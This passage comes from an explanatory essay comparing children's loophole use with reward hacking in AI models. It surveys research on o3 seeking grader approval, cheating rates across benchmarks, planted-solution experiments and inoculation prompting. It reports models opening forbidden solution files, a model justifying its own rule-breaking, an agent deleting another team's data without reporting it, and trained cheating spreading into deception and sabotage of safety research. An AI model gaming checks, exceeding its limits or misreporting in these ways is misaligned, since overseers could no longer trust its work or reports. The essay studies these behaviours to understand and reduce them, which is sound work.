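A narrow habit can't easily explain the promise results. A model that had only learned to break promises would break them whatever it believed about the grader. The late version's behaviour depended on what it expected to be rewarded, so in that sense it had something like a motive. But the measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, such as avoiding changes to itself. The measure also doesn't require the model to enjoy approval, as Griffiths's daughter presumably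 did.

If the late version of o3 was pursuing anything, it was the grader's approval itself, like a pupil who has stopped caring about the subject and wants only to know what will be in the exam. The girl uses a loophole for a different reason, since her father's displeasure is only a side effect that she wants to limit.

### How widely this applies

Other models may not behave this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear, perhaps because Olmo's training was too short or too uniform to produce it, or because the invented documents had less influence on how Olmo wrote programs.

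Bronson Schoen, a researcher on the o3 experiments, argues in an online comment that released Claude models behave differently because they had safety training, which those versions of o3 lacked. Schoen expects that an earlier version of Claude without that training would also hack rewards. When Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader during training, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

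In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues address why training would favour such a tendency. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

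An invented example shows why. Suppose a model is 10,000 times as likely to skip hard tests as to predict what the grader will reward, and that each reward doubles the weight of whichever tendency earned it. Skipping tests works on only one kind of task, while predicting the grader works on all of them. If the model trains for 15 rounds on the task where both work, both tendencies double 15 times, and skipping tests is still 10,000 times as likely. If it trains for one round on each of 15 different tasks, including that one, skipping tests doubles once and predicting the grader doubles 15 times, which makes predicting the grader about 1.6 times as likely as skipping tests.

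A pupil with many teachers is in a similar position, because finding out what each teacher gives marks for helps in every class, while learning one teacher's favourite phrases helps only in that teacher's class.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. If the hypothesis is right, Olmo's result and o3's could both be correct, because the outcome would depend on how each model was trained. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several related motives that training might favour equally, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise.

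### Which parts of the comparison hold

The comparison fails in several ways for every AI system so far. Nobody has shown a system gaming a task because it was funny, and no system has to live with its grader the way a child lives with a parent. An AI system's competing goals also come from a prompt or from training. Evolution and upbringing shaped the girl's goals too, but she didn't come to like films because liking them had earned her father's approval, whereas o3 probably came to follow its grader because doing so had been rewarded.

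Other parts of the comparison fail only for older systems such as the boat, which was given no request to interpret and could not model a judge or think of a trick before performing it. Many language models can work out what a user meant, and some take account of who is judging them. Although their training took a huge number of attempts, they can also find an exploit the first time they see a task, as the models with the gold rings did.

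In every case, what somebody said or rewarded differed from what they wanted, but the AI systems resemble different children. The boat is most like the girl with the crumbs, if we leave out her pleasure in the praise. A model that hands over a single ring is most like the girl with the tablet. The late version of o3 is more like a boy who keeps his promises as long as he thinks his teacher is giving marks for honesty. To find out whether he could be trusted, his teacher would have to see what he did when he thought the marks were for something else.

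## What makes loophole use and gaming more or less frequent

Going by parents' reports, a girl who lays her tablet on the table as a loophole at seven has probably given up the trick by fifteen, though she could surely still think of it. So ability can't be the only thing that determines how often people use loopholes. The wording of a request, the reasons behind it and the reaction afterwards could also matter. Researchers have tested several of these factors on language models by changing one instruction and counting the results, but they have done much less of this with children.

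### Why older children seem to stop

Parents surveyed by Bridgers and colleagues said that loophole use began, on average, at five or six and ended at about nine. Children's growing ability could explain why it starts but not why it stops, because eight- and nine-year-olds invent more loopholes in experiments than five-year-olds do.

One proposed reason is that parents stop believing the child was confused. If so, older children should expect a loophole to save them less trouble. The evidence conflicts. In the 2021 pilot, the older half of the children, aged six to ten, expected loopholes to cause 0.96 points less trouble than the younger half did, but Dinerstein's account of the larger study suggests the opposite. Neither study included teenagers, whose behaviour most needs explaining.

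This explanation also doesn't easily account for adults, who use loopholes too, as BOLD points out. A boss has no obvious reason to believe that an employee misread a simple request. Perhaps the excuse stops working on people who have heard it often, whatever the age of the person using it. A mother who has seen the tablet trick twenty times won't fall for it again, but a new teacher might. In that case, teenagers would save their loopholes for people outside the family, and parents would report a decline that had happened only at home.

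Children may also stop using loopholes because the joke gets less funny with repetition. If so, a child who starts at five and one who starts at eight should continue for about the same number of years. If they stop because parents expect more of older children, the child who starts later should stop after fewer years. The survey collected starting and stopping ages that could be used to compare these explanations, but only for the 62 children who had stopped.

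Older children may also need loopholes less, because a child who can get what she wants by bargaining has little reason to pretend she misunderstood. Robson and Kuczynski (2019), in *Deconstructing noncompliance*, interviewed 25 Canadian mothers who had sought help with the behaviour of a child aged 8 to 13. One mother's twelve-year-old would ask whether she could go to her friend's house early if she finished something early, which her mother thought was fair.

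Under-reporting by parents could make loophole use appear to decline with age even if children's behavior didn't change. The survey's average stopping age is almost certainly too low, and parents can easily miss an older child's minimal compliance or call it laziness. Some of the decline may be real, and the fading excuse is a plausible reason for it, but under-reporting is a better-supported explanation than either the excuse or the joke.

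### Whether capability explains how often models cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), it uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

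| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models with openly available weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In the table, newer models cheated less than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower rate than Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model had a much lower rate than Gemini 3.8 Flash. If greater capability led to more gaming, we would expect the opposite. But the companies may also have trained the newer models harder against cheating, so we can't tell from the table what effect capability has by itself. Small differences between the rates mean little, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs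 from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models on 23 security puzzles, in which the solver must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, 21 of the models tried to cheat at least once. The average model did so on 33 percent of the puzzles, nearly always by searching the web for a published solution. The researchers found no systematic relationship between how many puzzles a model solved honestly and how often it cheated.

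However, their measure of ability underrates capable models that cheat a lot, because it doesn't count a puzzle as solved if the model cheated on it. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 puzzles honestly when its instructions didn't forbid cheating, and 20 when they included a short ban.

How many puzzles a model solved honestly under the ban is probably a better measure of its ability. The six strongest models by that measure had tried to cheat on an average of 35 percent of puzzles before the ban, compared with 24 percent for the six weakest. This difference might be weak evidence that ability increases cheating, or it might be chance, because the rates among the strongest six ranged from 13 to 65 percent.

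AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated. Kouremetis and colleagues report that AISI attributed much of the variation to how companies train their models. AISI's automated monitor can miss cheating, so the reported rates are minimums. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect. A very capable model's low rate might therefore partly reflect undetected cheating.

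How often a model games a task may depend more on how hard the task is for that model than on the model's general capability. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, put a folder containing the solution and the tests into each of 89 programming tasks and used software to record each time an agent opened those files. Agents opened them more often on tasks that took longer to solve honestly. This could be partly because longer tasks give an agent more time to come across the folder, but in half of the runs where an agent opened the files, it first did so in the first quarter of the run.

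*Breaking Bad* (2026) examined a pattern of internal activity that strengthens as a model reports more failures, and identified it without using any examples of cheating. Slightly weakening the pattern in a Qwen model cut the cheating rate from 97 to 39 percent, and strengthening it increased cheating. In GPT-OSS, the pattern appeared in failing runs but didn't distinguish those that ended in cheating from those that didn't. Repeated failure therefore seems to make some models more likely to cheat, though Opus 4.8 also cheated on puzzles it could probably have solved.

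Nobody seems to have tested whether children use more loopholes when a chore is difficult. In most of the stories parents tell, the child could easily do what the parent wanted, such as a boy who sits in a dry bath even though he knows how to wash.

### Whether closing one gap opens another

A father whose child has used the tablet trick could add "and not on the table either" next time, which would close only that loophole. The psychologist Tomer Ullman suggested to BOLD that parents add "…and no funny business!", which covers every trick without naming any. No published experiment seems to have compared the two approaches, or counted children's loopholes before and after a parent reworded a request.

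Roth and colleagues made nearly the same comparison with models. They ran the 89 tasks with no warning, and then with four different warnings. One told the agent to avoid any unintended way to solve the task, and that there might be one. Another mentioned a possible information leak. Of the last two, one explicitly forbade files with solutions or tests, and the other forbade the folder itself. The table shows how often each agent opened the planted files.

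| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using a leak | No solution or test files | Don't read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

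For four of the five models, the vaguest warning, the one closest to "no funny business", roughly halved the rate of opening forbidden files, and naming the files nearly eliminated the behaviour. The fifth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, opened the files at least as often after vague warnings as with no warning, and still did so fairly often when the instruction named the folder.

Some of the behaviour in the first column may have been innocent. The folder contained a note on what the files were for, but no instruction to leave them alone. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the solution and offered to redo the task without it. A clearer instruction would prevent cases like this, even if it didn't affect a model that knew it was doing something unwanted.

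GLM-5.2's behavior may be the closest match yet to a child's loophole. After being told not to read the folder's contents, the model ran two of the programs inside. It then considered whether this was allowed and wrote, "The instruction says don't read content, not don't run." Like the girl with the tablet, it interpreted the words in a way that permitted its actions, although it seems to have arrived at this interpretation only after running the programs.

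This experiment can't show whether a warning leads models to cheat in other ways, because the software monitored only the planted files. A model that left those files alone and cheated in another way would count as honest.

Kouremetis and colleagues checked whether agents cheated by searching the web for solutions or by looking for the answer in the files and settings of the computer they were working on. The short ban was a request to do neither. A stricter version listed the forbidden actions and included a notice that the evaluation was monitored and a threat of automatic failure.

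| | No ban | Short ban | Strict ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which the average model tried to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Attempts that used web searches | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Attempts that searched the computer | 15 | 29 | 20 |
| Puzzles the average model solved honestly | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

Web searches became much rarer, but searches of the computer did not. Seven models that had never searched the computer without a ban did so under the strict ban. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that bans may redirect some cheating. However, web attempts fell by 136 under the strict ban while attempts on the computer rose by 5, so most of the missing web searches can't have turned into computer searches. The models that stopped cheating mostly seem to have tried the puzzles instead, and they solved more of them.

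It isn't clear how much of the improvement under the strict ban came from its list and how much from its threat. In seven cases, a model mentioned the ban in its reasoning and then broke it. The Decoder describes similar examples from AISI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but carried them out anyway, and Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

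A model's cheating rate on one test is also a poor guide to its rate on another. Roth and colleagues gave four of their models some of the impossible programming tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, and all four cheated on at least 78 percent of them. On a third test, EvilGenie, none cheated more than 2 percent of the time. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often of the four but cheated least on the impossible tasks. A company that chose a model for its low rate on one test could still find that it cheats often at work.

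Banning reward hacking may work better if the model can also report the problem. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) gave eight models a brief instruction to avoid reward hacking and to leave a task unfinished if they couldn't do it honestly. Six still cheated sometimes. A formal written policy reduced cheating further, to 9.7 percent overall. When models had both the policy and a tool for reporting the problem, six of the eight stopped completely, and most of the remaining cheating came from two Gemini models.

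The reporting tool gave the models a safe way to say that something was wrong. The psychologists' account predicts that a safe way to object would also reduce children's use of loopholes, but this has not been confirmed.

### Whether reasons help

If a father says "No more M&M's, because I want you to eat your dinner" instead of just "No more M&M's", it's harder for his daughter to claim she thought gummy bears were allowed. But she still wants sweets, and the reason gives her something to argue with. She can promise to eat all her dinner, or point out that dinner is three hours away.

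Bregant's stories about library books showed that children can use a reason to judge what someone else did. It is much less clear whether children use fewer loopholes when their parents explain rules than when their parents simply insist on them, partly because of how psychologists count disobedience. Robson and Kuczynski describe a behavioural tradition that defines noncompliance as failing to do exactly what a parent asked, immediately. Programmes based on it teach parents to give firm commands and back them with consequences such as time-outs. A boy who is told to get in the bath and immediately climbs into a dry one has arguably complied under this definition, so a study that used it might count his loophole as obedience.

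Researchers in a different tradition see resistance as a healthy sign of growing independence, which parents should guide rather than suppress. Of the 25 mothers Robson and Kuczynski interviewed about everyday resistance, 17 described firm enforcement and 15 described helping the child assert herself more skilfully, so at least seven described both. The interviews weren't about loopholes and couldn't show which approach led to fewer of them.

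In a simple experiment, a researcher might tell 50 children not to take any more stickers from a box, and tell another 50 the same thing but add that the next class needs the stickers. The researcher could then count how many children in each group took stickers from a second box nearby.

The experiment by Roth and colleagues accidentally included roughly this comparison. The instruction not to open solution or test files ended with a reason, "in order to solve the task on your own", while the instruction not to read the folder included none. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 6 of 86 runs with the reason and 14 of 86 without it. The difference could be due to chance, or to the two instructions forbidding different things. The other models opened the files too rarely under either instruction to show any effect.

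Anthropic has made the largest known attempt to govern a model with reasons. In January 2026, it published a new constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. The constitution replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. The case for giving reasons resembles the case for explaining rules to a child. Someone who understands a reason can apply it to situations that nobody thought to put on a list. Firm rules are harder to argue around, which matters most where a single clever exception could do great harm.

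Models can also use a rule's purpose to argue for an exception to it. In one of their warnings, Roth and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 not to exploit a leak and to solve the task as intended. The model was trying to crack a password and its method was too slow, so it opened the solution file to see which method the solution used. It described this as "the intended approach, distinct from the answer-leak in the test file". A child who promises to eat her dinner makes the same kind of argument, and neither argument is entirely unreasonable.

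No published study seems to have measured how the constitution affects gaming. Opus 5.5 games less often than Opus 5, but this doesn't show that the constitution reduced gaming, because Anthropic could have changed many other things between the two models. To isolate the constitution's effect, Anthropic could train one copy of a model on the rules and the reasons and another on the rules alone, then give both a task with a shortcut that no rule mentions.

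### Laughter, punishment and permission

A parent's reaction could easily affect what a child does next time. Parents sometimes laugh at loopholes, and BOLD suggests that children may use them partly to get a laugh and improve their chances of getting away with it. If so, an amused parent is rewarding the behaviour. Ullman, however, told BOLD that he "wouldn't be in the business of trying to drive the behavior down".

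The effect of punishment is harder to predict, since children of stricter parents could use loopholes either more or less often. No study seems to have followed families to find out. Even if children in families that laughed a lot turned out to use more loopholes, the laughter might not be the cause, because those children might just be funnier.

Children may also learn loopholes by watching other children. A boy who sees his sister get told off for laying her tablet on the table learns that it annoys their father, but he also learns the trick. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested something similar in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of agents cheated. Most still copied the cheat when it was labeled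 "rejected", and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down.

The habit carried over to new problems. When the record contained nothing to copy, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record. In these experiments, labeling a cheat as rejected did little to cancel the effect of showing it. But the label was a weak punishment, because it applied to a teammate's work rather than the agent's own.

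Rewarding an act in training makes it more common, and can also affect other behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported giving a model documents that described ways to cheat at programming tasks, then training it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to misbehave in ways that had not been rewarded, including deceiving people and sabotaging AI safety research. Bordoloi (2025), in *The Cheating Machine*, illustrates the original problem with a teacher who marks essays only by their length. In that analogy, the surprising finding is that a pupil who had learned to pad his essays might then start sabotaging the school. Faisal reports that further Anthropic research, published in August 2026, again linked cheating learned in training to more serious misbehaviour.

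The proposed explanation is that the model learned something more general than the cheat. If its instructions imply that it should solve a problem honestly, rewarding it for cheating also rewards it for doing what people don't want. That tendency can appear in situations unrelated to programming.

To remedy this, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model kept cheating in training, but much less of the other misbehaviour developed. When a cheat is permitted, it no longer goes against people's wishes, so rewarding it doesn't strengthen a tendency to go against them. Similarly, a child who bluffs her grandfather in a card game isn't learning to lie to him about her homework, because everyone playing has agreed to the bluffing.

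It may also work for a simpler reason. If an instruction already makes a model cheat in 99 of 100 attempts, reward can change little about its behavior. The model cheats because of the instruction, and may stop when the instruction is removed.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) found something like this in two small Qwen models. The models had to solve number puzzles but could cheat by tampering with the program that checked their answers. When the researchers added a sentence during training about how to make the test pass, the models cheated nearly every time. When the researchers removed it, the cheating almost disappeared.

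This result comes from one kind of puzzle and concerns only the cheat itself, not its spread to other misbehaviour. If leaving out a sentence can stop the cheating, a user who happens to write something similar might start it again. Permission also doesn't fix the faulty test, so the model still learns how to exploit it, and developers who want honest work still have to find the fault.

A father could try a version of this by telling his daughter, "Put the tablet down, and see if you can find a way round it." If she then laid it on the table and kept watching, she would be doing what he had invited her to do, so it wouldn't be a loophole. Nobody seems to have tested whether the invitation would lead her to use fewer loopholes on evenings when he didn't give it, or would just make her better at finding them.
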